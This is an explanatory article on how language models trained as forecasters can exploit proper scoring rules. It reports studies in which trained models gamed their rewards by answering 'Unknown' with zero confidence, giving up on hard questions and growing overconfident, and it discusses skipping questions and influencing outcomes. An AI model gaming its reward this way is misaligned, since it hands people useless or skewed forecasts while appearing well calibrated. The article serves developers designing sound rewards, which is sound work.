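# How heavily optimized forecasting models can exploit proper scoring rules

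## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the recorded outcome into a score. Meteorologists, economists and the organizers of forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to grade forecasts such as "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow". AI developers now also use them as rewards when training language models to predict events. A scoring rule is *proper* if the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. In theory, a strictly proper rule is *incentive compatible*, which is economists' term for a scheme where honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy.

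A proper scoring rule's guarantee is a theorem, so it holds only when the theorem's premises do. A good score can come from knowing more about the world, but it can also come from a badly worded question or from a forecaster helping to bring about what it predicted. People with good forecasting records seldom look for these other ways to score well, but a model trained hard on its score may end up using them, whether or not anyone, including the model, planned it.

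### The Brier score and the log score

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list two scores as the common ones for event probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, treat as the mark of an uninformed forecast. Developers who train on the Brier score flip its sign, so that a higher reward is better. (For questions with more than two options, some researchers add up the squared gaps over all the options, which makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1.)

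The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better and zero is perfect. There is no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Because training code can't make much use of an infinite score, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, count any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which makes the worst score about −6.91. They point out that the floored version is no longer exactly proper. Once a probability is below the floor, lowering it further adds no penalty if the event happens.

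Both scores date from the early 1950s. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950, Good proposed the log score in 1952, and John McCarthy first stated the general property clearly in 1956.

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p, and reports r. Its expected score is

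p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which multiplies out to r² − 2pr + p, and that is the same as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster chooses only r. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, and the second term does not contain r. So the honest report has a lower expected score than any other report, which is what "strictly proper" means.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the report and the belief, so reporting 50% also gives 0.25. The 90% report scores better than the honest one whenever the event happens, which the forecaster expects seven times out of ten, but it scores so badly the other three times that it is worse on average. The log score is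 also proper, but it penalizes the 90% report more than the 50% report. With natural logarithms, where higher is better, the expected scores are −0.61 for the honest report, −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%.

An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is highest for a coin flip, at 0.25, and falls to 0.21 for a 70% event, 0.09 for a 90% event, and less than 0.01 for a 99% event. Two honest forecasters can therefore have very different average scores because one had harder questions.

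"True probability" here means the probability given what the forecaster knows. Two forecasters can honestly report different probabilities if only one has read the relevant court filing, and that one will score better on average. Ye and colleagues divide a forecasting model's shortfall into an information gap (it failed to find evidence) and a reporting gap (it stated something other than what its evidence supported). A proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to close both gaps, since finding evidence also improves its expected score.

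### Five assumptions

The proof above goes through only if all of the following hold.

1. Every question counts. The proof compares two reports on the same question. It does not cover a forecaster that can also skip the question, and since an honest forecaster expects 0.09 on one question and 0.25 on another, the choice of questions can matter more than the quality of the answers.

2. The recorded outcome is the event meant. The 1 or 0 in the formula is whatever the resolver puts there. (The resolver is the person, vote, data source or model that applies the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a question counts as yes or no.) If a forecaster expects the resolver to get a question wrong, its best report is the probability of the wrong answer.

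3. Scoring does not depend on the outcome. A forecast has to have the same chance of getting a score, and the same weight, after a yes as after a no. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, an organizer can safely multiply all scores by a positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on what happened, because no report changes that amount. A multiplier that differs between yes and no is another matter. If the organizer throws away half of the questions that come out no, a forecaster with a 70% belief faces odds of 0.70 to 0.15 instead of 0.70 to 0.30, and its best report becomes 82%.

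4. The forecaster cannot influence the event. The proof holds p fixed while r varies. If publishing the forecast changes p (a *performative* forecast), or if the forecaster can act on the event in some other way, then the leftover term p(1 − p) is no longer a constant. The forecaster can shrink it by making the event more certain in either direction.

5. The expected score is what is really being maximized. Waghmare and Ziegel state this one openly: their forecaster is rational and picks the report with the lowest expected penalty. Someone who only cares about finishing first in a contest is doing something else, and so is a training algorithm that rescales the scores before using them.

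Anyone who has run a forecasting tournament has seen most of these assumptions fail, but the forecasters are now heavily optimized models.

### Outcome-based training

Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning in which a model's forecasts earn a reward computed from what happened. The procedure in Ye and colleagues' work is typical. The developers take a question from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, whose answer is already known. They hide the answer and pick a date before the question closed. The model gets the question and a search tool that returns only news articles from that date or earlier. It searches, reads, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this 16 times for the same question and date, and because its output is partly random the 16 forecasts differ. A program scores each one with the negative Brier score. The developers then adjust the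 model's internal weights so that it becomes more likely to produce text like that of the forecasts that beat the group's average, and less likely to produce text like the rest. The adjustment covers everything the model wrote along the way, searches and reasoning included. Then comes the next batch of questions. (GRPO, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues adapt, adds some details, and one of them bears on assumption 5.)

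This invented example has four sampled forecasts for an event whose true probability is 70%. Each forecast's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, and it sets how strongly the update favors that forecast.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 |
| 60% | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
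| 70% | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 |
| 90% | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

The update pushes the model hardest toward 90% if the event happens and toward 50% if it doesn't. The honest forecast scores best only in the last column. Levy (2026) makes the same point with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a single training step rewards a forecast of 100% the most. The theorem is about averages, so the developer has to supply enough questions for the honest forecast's advantage to appear.

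Training a model with a proper scoring rule can improve its forecasts if there are enough resolved events to train on. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available language model, on 1,028 events at several dates each (3,965 event-date pairs). On later, unseen events, its multi-option Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better. To find the source of the gain, they saved the articles that the model had collected before and after training and had different models forecast from each set. Better articles lowered the score by 0.011 to 0.016, and better use of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06. These are legitimate improvements of the kind the scoring rule is meant to encourage.

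### Why training presses harder on the assumptions than a tournament does

Tournament organizers mostly select forecasters, by asking questions and keeping the people who do well. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, says that Good Judgment, the company that certifies "Superforecasters", requires at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider someone. The people who meet this requirement already had forecasting habits when they started, and a hundred Brier scores probably don't change those habits much.

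Training has far more trials, and it changes the forecaster after each batch. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) used 10,000 Polymarket questions and added 100,000 generated by a program. At four forecasts per question, one pass over all of them produces 440,000 scored forecasts. If a trick turns up by accident in one forecast out of a thousand, a person answering 100 questions will most likely never stumble on it. In the training run it will turn up about 440 times even if it stays that rare, and training will make it more common if it improves the score.

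Norms may also keep a human forecaster from exploiting a loophole in a question's fine print, because colleagues would see, the client wanted to know about the actual event, or it feels like cheating. A training loop has no equivalent restraint unless a developer writes one into the reward. So far, developers have mostly penalized basic output errors. Ye and colleagues deduct points for badly formatted answers and calls to nonexistent tools. Turtel and colleagues deduct points for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations.

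And the model does not have to intend anything. Levy describes the mechanism with a hard problem on which a model makes 32 attempts and gets one right: the update strongly reinforces the reasoning in that one attempt, whatever it was. The same goes for an attempt that scored well because of a loophole. No step in the procedure requires the model to know that there is a loophole, or a score. Turtel and colleagues saw how far a model can drift without anyone wanting it to. Some of their runs without safeguards produced answers that switched between Chinese and English in mid-sentence. They also let the model see each question only once, because a model that meets old questions again after learning from their outcomes starts to memorize the answers. (Memorizing is not dishonest, oddly enough. A model that remembers the answer and says 100% is reporting its true probability. It just isn't forecasting.)

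There is considerable evidence that trained models exploit assumption 5, since both teams measured overconfidence that came from the way the standard training algorithm rescales rewards. For the other four assumptions, there is only an argument about how models could exploit them, and neither team set out to look for this.

The argument deserves somewhat less weight because it is easy to exaggerate the contrast with people, who also game forecasting contests. Organizers plan for this. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and bots, hides its professional forecasters' numbers from the bots so that they can't copy them, and ranks bots by total score so that none can win with a few lucky answers. Karger and colleagues gave AI teams only 24 hours with each set of questions, to leave less time for gaming the system. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting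 Agenda*, complains that people in prediction markets constantly game resolution criteria.

However, training can reinforce only what the model does at some point. A trick that the model would produce once in a billion forecasts will almost certainly never appear in a run of 440,000, however much reward it would have earned. Random outcomes can also keep a model from learning a weak signal. Levy trained a small model on school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy rewarded the model for the right answer. In another, Levy treated the right answer as a probability, flipped a weighted coin, and scored the model against the resulting 0 or 100. With one set of coin flips, the second version learned almost as well as the first. With another set, it did little better than a model that got no reward for accuracy. Since noise can keep a small model from learning the right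 answer, it can also keep a model from learning a loophole that improves its Brier score by only a hundredth of a point.

The use of past events matters even more. Every event in Ye and colleagues' training set was over before training began, so nothing the model wrote could have changed the outcomes. Training therefore could not have rewarded the model for influencing events, and assumption 4 held by construction. The assumption is no longer guaranteed if a developer trains on live questions while other people read the forecasts.

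### How AI forecasters compare with expert humans in late 2026

Honest forecasting can't achieve an expected Brier score below p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability given everything anyone could know in advance. The closer models come to this limit, the larger the share of any further improvement that has to come from one of the scoring rule's assumptions failing. Nobody knows the limit for questions about politics or business, but the best human forecasters are a useful reference point for progress toward it, and AI systems now roughly match them.

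As recently as 2024, in the first round of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters (people with proven records in earlier tournaments) clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

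Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts in that comparison are two years old. Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that newer models and superforecasters have not forecast any of the same questions. The institute compares them by statistical extrapolation, which it says gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas its Superforecasters normally work in teams, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection about the baseline is correct. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

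The objection about timing doesn't apply to Metaculus's tournaments, because its ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Hatch would answer that Metaculus professionals aren't Superforecasters, which is true, but the distinction seems unlikely to be worth 20 points.

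Open contests provide similar but less rigorous evidence. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, and that other AIs came second and fifth. It cautions that entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the questions run for only four months. Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Alexander reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions (if X happens, how likely is Y?), and that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI itself. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems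 in mathematics that year.

Outcome-based training contributed little to many of the systems at the top of these tables. They are general-purpose language models, often several combined, with good search tools and careful instructions. One man built the winner of the September cup in less than 150 hours. Ye and colleagues' trained model scored 0.626 on a test where Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model with no special forecasting training, scored 0.624.

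## Choosing which questions to answer, and which answers to be scored on

Assumption 1, that every question counts, fails if a forecaster can choose which questions to answer. Such a forecaster can honestly state its probability every time and still get a better score than someone who knows more. People on forecasting platforms can do this by skipping hard questions. A model in training can't skip questions, because the developer supplies them, but it can write something that the scoring program can't read. On an open-ended question ("Who will be the next prime minister?"), it can also give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state zero confidence in it, which counts as perfect calibration. Three research teams have trained small models that learned to do this.

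### Skipping hard questions

Suppose a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16. The expected score of an honest forecast, p(1 − p), is 0.16 at 20% and at 80%, and higher (worse) in between. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this forecaster should skip every question between 20% and 80%, even if it knows the exact probability, because answering would be expected to worsen its average. Between 40% and 60%, answering worsens the average whatever happens. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores 0.2025 at best.

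Choosing which questions to skip can affect a forecaster's average score more than skill does. Suppose there are 200 questions, half with a 10% chance of a yes and half with a 40% chance. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and answers every question can expect an average Brier score of 0.165, where lower is better. A weaker forecaster says 20% on every question where the true chance is 10% and skips the rest. Its expected average is 0.10, so it ranks higher even though every probability it gave was wrong.

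Skipping also leads to more skipping, because as the forecaster's average improves, more questions would make it worse. Once the average has improved to 0.09, the forecaster should skip every question to which it assigns a probability between 10% and 90%. If nothing stops it, it will end up answering only questions that are practically settled. A minimum number of questions, like the hundred that Good Judgment requires, limits this, but the forecaster can still seek out the hundred easiest.

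Many platforms therefore use relative scores, which subtract the crowd's score on the same question. Answering a hard question then doesn't necessarily hurt a forecaster, because the crowd does badly on it too. But if the platform averages the relative scores, a forecaster can still gain by skipping questions. One that usually beats the crowd by 0.05 raises its average margin only by answering questions where it expects to beat the crowd by more than that. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, the crowd says 5% and the forecaster knows the event won't happen. Forecasting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, so a perfect forecast would lower this forecaster's average margin.

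Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them solves this problem, because every improvement on the crowd then adds to the total. However, summing can also reward forecasters for copying the crowd on every question. Suppose two people have forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%.

| | Average of the two others' Brier scores | Copier's Brier score | Copier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
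| The event happens | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| It does not happen | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The copier gains 0.04 either way without knowing what the question is about. The gain always equals the variance of the other forecasts, so the copier gains points wherever the others disagree. Sempere and Lawsen prove the general result and point out that copying also makes the crowd's forecast slow to respond to news. People who copy the crowd on hundreds of questions rarely come back to update, so their old forecasts outweigh the new ones.

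There is some evidence that human forecasters have gained by answering more questions. In 2021, Metaculus's points system rewarded this, and forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two authors, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the crowd. That person had clearly gained from answering many questions, though this doesn't show that they copied anyone.

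### The platform developer's reply, and the remedies

A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for the public tournaments Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, defended summed relative scores in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion with Sempere. He argued that people earn points for improving on the crowd's forecast, which is what the platform wants. Because skipping a question earns no points, he saw no need to force people to answer, and copying the crowd earns none either.

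Whether he is right about copying depends on what the platform subtracts. If it subtracts the score of the crowd's combined forecast, the copier gets exactly zero. If it subtracts the average of the individual forecasters' scores, as in the table, the copier gains points without risk. He conceded that the incentives are imperfect in some cases, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. That priority is sensible for a website that depends on volunteers, but it doesn't help a developer training a model, which will answer as many questions as the developer likes.

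Sempere's example of an imperfect case was a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The difference between 0% and 3% matters a great deal to people living downstream but earns a forecaster almost no points. A forecaster who believes p when the crowd's forecast is c expects an honest forecast to beat the crowd's Brier score by (p − c)². Correcting 3% to 0% on the dam therefore gains 0.0009, while correcting 60% to 50% on a football match gains 0.01, eleven times as much. Under the log score, the dam correction gains more, 0.030 compared with 0.020 for the match. Sempere had also tried multiplying the points on important questions, which is safe as long as the organizer fixes the multiplier in advance.

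Each of the other common remedies leaves something open.

Sempere and Lawsen recommend making every question compulsory, which removes the incentive to skip questions within a contest because everyone's average covers the same set. Forecasters can still choose which contests to enter and which results to publicize afterwards. A less strict alternative fills in the crowd's median wherever someone hasn't answered, then averages over all questions. Each honest answer then improves the expected average by (p − c)² divided by the number of questions, where p is the forecaster's probability and c is the crowd's median, so forecasters no longer have a range of probabilities to avoid. However, someone who answers nothing gets the crowd's score, and someone who answers early gets no credit for doing so.

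Difficulty adjustment corrects scores for how hard each question was, usually estimated from other people's scores. This would expose the weak forecaster who answered only the 10% questions. But an average of adjusted scores behaves like an average of relative scores, so someone who usually does well still has a reason to skip questions where they expect only a small advantage.

Peer scores compare each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. If the comparison is with the average of their scores, forecasters can gain by copying the crowd's forecast under both the Brier score and the log score. Organizers can prevent copying by hiding the crowd's forecast until people have committed to their own. Peer scores also give forecasters a reason to make others score worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens fake accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the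 questions she has answered.

No published experiment shows a trained model skipping hard questions to protect its average score, and standard outcome-based training does little to encourage this. The training algorithm compares each forecast only with the model's other forecasts on the same question, so a question with near-even odds doesn't put the model at a disadvantage relative to an easy one. Training encourages skipping a question when failing to answer it earns a higher reward than answering.

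### Forecasts that the scoring program cannot read

Language models sometimes reason at length and then leave out the probability, and the developer has to give such answers a score. Turtel and colleagues gave a missing forecast 1.0 in training, the worst possible Brier score, and 0.25 in evaluation, the same score as a forecast of 50%. They did not compare the two values as training rewards.

A calibrated model never gains from a missing forecast scored at 0.25, at least on yes-or-no questions, because its expected score is never worse than that. But an overconfident model can gain. If it says 90% on a coin flip, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, so it would do better to give an unreadable answer. In general, a missing forecast scored at 0.25 beats a readable one whenever 50% is closer to the true probability than the number the model would have given. If the true probability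 is 70%, the model does better not to answer when it would say 95%, though not when it would say 85%.

The model could get the same 0.25 by saying 50%, and could do better by learning the true probability. But training can only reinforce what the model actually produces, and a badly overconfident model might produce garbled text more often than it says 50%. If it then stopped giving readable forecasts on hard questions, it would also stop getting the feedback that could have corrected its overconfidence on them.

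A penalty of 1.0 removes the incentive to give an unreadable answer, since no readable forecast can score worse, but it adds some noise. Suppose that an event happens and the model's four attempts are 70%, 50%, 30% and something unreadable. The unreadable answer lowers the group's average reward so much that the 30% forecast ends up only 0.03 below it, so the update barely discourages that poor forecast. Without the unreadable answer, the 30% forecast would have been 0.21 below the average.

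This noise fades if unreadable answers become rare, as they do under a harsh penalty. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from Thinking Machines, a company that rents out model-training software, uses a reward that gives 0.75 for a constant forecast of 50% and 0 for a malformed answer. For GLM-5.3, one of the models trained with this recipe, 98.6% of answers were readable before training and at least 99.95% at every check afterwards. Its average reward on later, unseen questions rose from 0.795 to 0.848, so the penalty doesn't seem to have hindered learning.

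The figure of 0.25 also assumes only two outcomes. If a question has four options and the developer adds up the squared gaps over all of them, an honest forecaster with no information scores 0.75. If a missing forecast still scored 0.25, even a perfectly calibrated model would get a better score by not answering when it had no information.

Nobody has shown a trained model garbling its yes-or-no forecasts to avoid a bad score. Some of Turtel and colleagues' runs produced gibberish, but training gave a missing forecast the maximum penalty of 1.0, so gibberish can't have helped the model escape a worse one.

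### Wrong answers with zero confidence

Open-ended questions let a model choose the event on which it is scored, because it supplies both an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The Brier score is then the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). An honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected score of p(1 − p), while the answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence always scores a perfect zero. If the Brier score is the whole reward, the model does best by giving up on every question that it isn't certain about.

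In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its measured calibration was perfect. Calibration alone is therefore a very poor measure of whether a model is useful.

Their remedy is to pay for being right as well. The model gets one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the Brier score has an expected value of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), by the same algebra as for an ordinary forecast. The expected reward is

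p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true confidence and lowers the reward otherwise. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and "Unknown" earns nothing. Damani and colleagues' theorem is that the reward encourages both honest confidence and the best available answer.

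Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer another way to understand such rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, building on a quiz design by Kalai and colleagues. In the quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A player expects to gain from answering only if its chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of 60% is like being offered a quiz at every threshold from 0 to 1, entering those with thresholds below 0.6 and skipping the rest. If each quiz is weighted in proportion to 1 − t, so that lower thresholds count more, the total payoff is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. The player's expected payoff is highest when it states its actual confidence, because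 overstating it means entering quizzes where it expects to lose points, and understating it means missing quizzes where it expects to gain.

### What Damani and colleagues measured

The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. To create uncertainty, Damani and colleagues removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, and always left eight paragraphs in total. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 of these examples. A program marked an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

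Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The gap was 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for the model trained on the combined reward. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

The first model had learned to state a confidence between 90% and 100% almost every time. Asking it to analyze its own uncertainty before giving a number only reduced the gap to 0.34, so the improvement came mostly from the reward and not from the instructions. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward roughly halved the calibration gap, from 0.46 to 0.21. (A gap of 0.21 is still large. A model that learns honest confidence on one kind of question doesn't fully carry it over to others.)

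### Why the log score fails

The theorem doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. If the model gets one point for a right answer plus the log score of its confidence, an honest answer with probability p has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

"Unknown" with 0% confidence again earns zero. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The expected reward becomes positive only at about 65%, so the model should answer "Unknown" whenever its best answer is less likely than that to be right. Deliberately giving a less likely answer that could still be right earns less than "Unknown", and the expected reward is lowest, at −0.31, for an answer with a 27% chance.

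Tan and colleagues prove that if the confidence part of the reward is proper, the model has no reason to give wrong answers as long as a right answer at near-zero confidence is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one. Correctness plus the Brier score just meets this condition, since a right answer at zero confidence gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. The log score fails because a right answer at zero confidence gets minus infinity, and no finite bonus for correctness can make up for that. Doubling the weight of the Brier score also fails. A right answer at zero confidence then gets −1, and a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which still gets 0, beats any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right.

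A developer can remove the log score's incentive to be wrong by giving the score less weight and keeping confidence away from 0% and 100%. Tan and colleagues use a weight of about 0.19, which removes the incentive for any confidence above 1/203, so a developer only has to stop the model from reporting a lower confidence than that.

### Trained models do give up, mostly on hard questions

In 2025, the evidence that models would exploit the log score on realistic questions was weak. Damani and colleagues built an artificial task in which the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and had to guess the next one. They told the model that it could answer −1, which is never right, with zero confidence. With the log score in its reward, the model gave that answer on nearly every question. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA,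 however, the model trained with the log score did not exploit it this way, and its accuracy was 59.5%, only a little lower than with the Brier score.

Tan and colleagues looked again with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and separated the questions by difficulty. On a similar version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, they found these accuracies after training:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
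|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double-weight Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracy losses follow the order that the theory predicts. Correctness plus Brier barely reduces accuracy. Double-weight Brier, which makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of being correct is below 50%, cuts accuracy by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log score, with its threshold of 65%, reduces accuracy the most of the three mixed rewards. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

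This is the clearest case so far of trained models exploiting a failure of assumption 1, but the incentive only roughly predicts their behavior. On Big-Math, a collection of math problems, the model solved about 32% of the hard ones when it was trained on correctness alone. That is far below both thresholds, so it should have given up on most of them, yet it still solved 32% with double-weight Brier and 27% with the log score. But on the harder problems of DeepMath-103K, both rewards drove its accuracy to zero, even on easy problems, of which it could have solved 53%. Perhaps the model was below the threshold on nearly everything early in training and gave up before it could improve. After that, it would have produced no real attempts for the training to reinforce. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models give up.

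They also point out that a developer might not notice a model giving up on hard questions, because its overall accuracy can still rise throughout training if it improves on the rest.

A reward that passes the theoretical test can still produce a less accurate model. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that gives the stated confidence q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It gives no incentive to be wrong, but on the easy DeepMath problems it led to an accuracy of 33%, compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone. One plausible reason is that it gives very little reward for an unlikely answer that turns out to be right. If an answer has a small probability p of being right, a model that states its confidence honestly receives only about p²/2 on average, half of what it would receive under correctness plus Brier. The proof shows which behavior has the highest expected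 reward, but training may not find that behavior if its advantage is tiny.

### OpenForecaster's extra point for being right

The same problem has come up in forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 open-ended questions that other language models had written from news articles. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gives a name and a probability, and another model checks whether the name matches the one in the article.

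They first trained on the same combined reward as Damani and colleagues. In theory, this reward gives the model no reason to answer "Unknown", but the trained model did so in about 40% of its samples, with a confidence near zero.

Chandak and colleagues explain that the reward gives the model little incentive to guess on hard questions. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with an honest 5% confidence scores 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" scores 0. But 19 times out of 20 the guess is wrong and scores slightly below 0, so it takes many such questions for the occasional success to outweigh the failures.

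Overconfidence makes things worse, as it does with unreadable forecasts. The expected reward, p² − (q − p)², turns negative when the stated confidence q is more than twice the true probability p. A model that says 15% when its guess has a 5% chance of being right earns −0.0075 on average, so it would do better to answer "Unknown". Doubling a small probability is an easy mistake, and a model that is still learning to state its confidence will make it often, so the theorem's guarantee for calibrated models doesn't cover it.

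Chandak and colleagues added a second point for a correct answer. This raises the expected reward of an honest attempt from p² to p + p², so a guess with a 5% chance of being right is now worth 0.0525 instead of 0.0025. If the model states 15% confidence in that guess, it still earns 0.0425 on average, so it still has good reason to guess. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't change the incentive to be honest. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy rose, and the score that combines correctness and confidence stayed equally good. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse on that combined measure than if it had always stated zero confidence.

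For yes-or-no questions, they kept the plain negative Brier score, since the model has no answer to choose there. They also subtracted a point if the program couldn't read the answer or the probability.

The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, got a better combined score on 302 later questions than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, though several other large models named the right answer more often. Answering "Unknown" in about 40% of samples had lowered the trained model's accuracy, which rose once the reward made guessing worthwhile.

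Developers can also stop the confidence score from influencing the answer. Damani and colleagues tested a version in which the Brier reward adjusted only the part of the text where the model discusses and states its confidence. They started from a model they had already trained for correctness and got 62.0% accuracy. The model did not collapse, because training could no longer reward it for choosing a worse answer. This protection makes calibration somewhat worse, with a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.03 for the combined reward.

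Another approach is to give a fixed reward for "I don't know". Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. Accuracy held up at 62.1%, but the calibration gap was 0.31, nearly as bad as with no confidence reward. A fixed reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so it has no incentive to distinguish 55% from 95%.

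## Questions that are annulled or close early

Organizers can also annul a question, removing it from the scoring without a yes or no, if its wording doesn't cover what happened or if nobody can establish the facts. They can close a question early, usually because the event has already happened. Either practice is harmless if it affects yeses and noes alike. Otherwise, assumption 3 fails, and a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than its true probability.

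### The outcome-weight formula

Suppose a forecast counts with weight w1 if the event happens and weight w0 if it does not. A weight can be a multiplier on the score, or the chance that the organizer scores the question at all. A forecaster that believes p and reports r then has an expected Brier score of

p·w1·(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·w0·r².

With equal weights, the best report depends only on the odds of yes to no, which are p to 1 − p. Unequal weights change those odds to p·w1 to (1 − p)·w0, so the best report becomes

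p·w1 / (p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0).

The same substitution works for the log score and for every other strictly proper rule. Only the ratio of the weights matters. If w1 is twice w0, the forecaster should report twice its honest odds. (The same formula turns up inside a common training algorithm, for different reasons.)

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a ceasefire. If one happens, the organizer will annul the question half of the time, because partial truces leave people arguing about what counts. If the fighting continues, the organizer will annul it only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such questions, 300 end in a ceasefire, and the organizer annuls 150 of them. Of the other 700, the organizer annuls 35. That leaves 150 yeses among 815 scored questions, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 18%.

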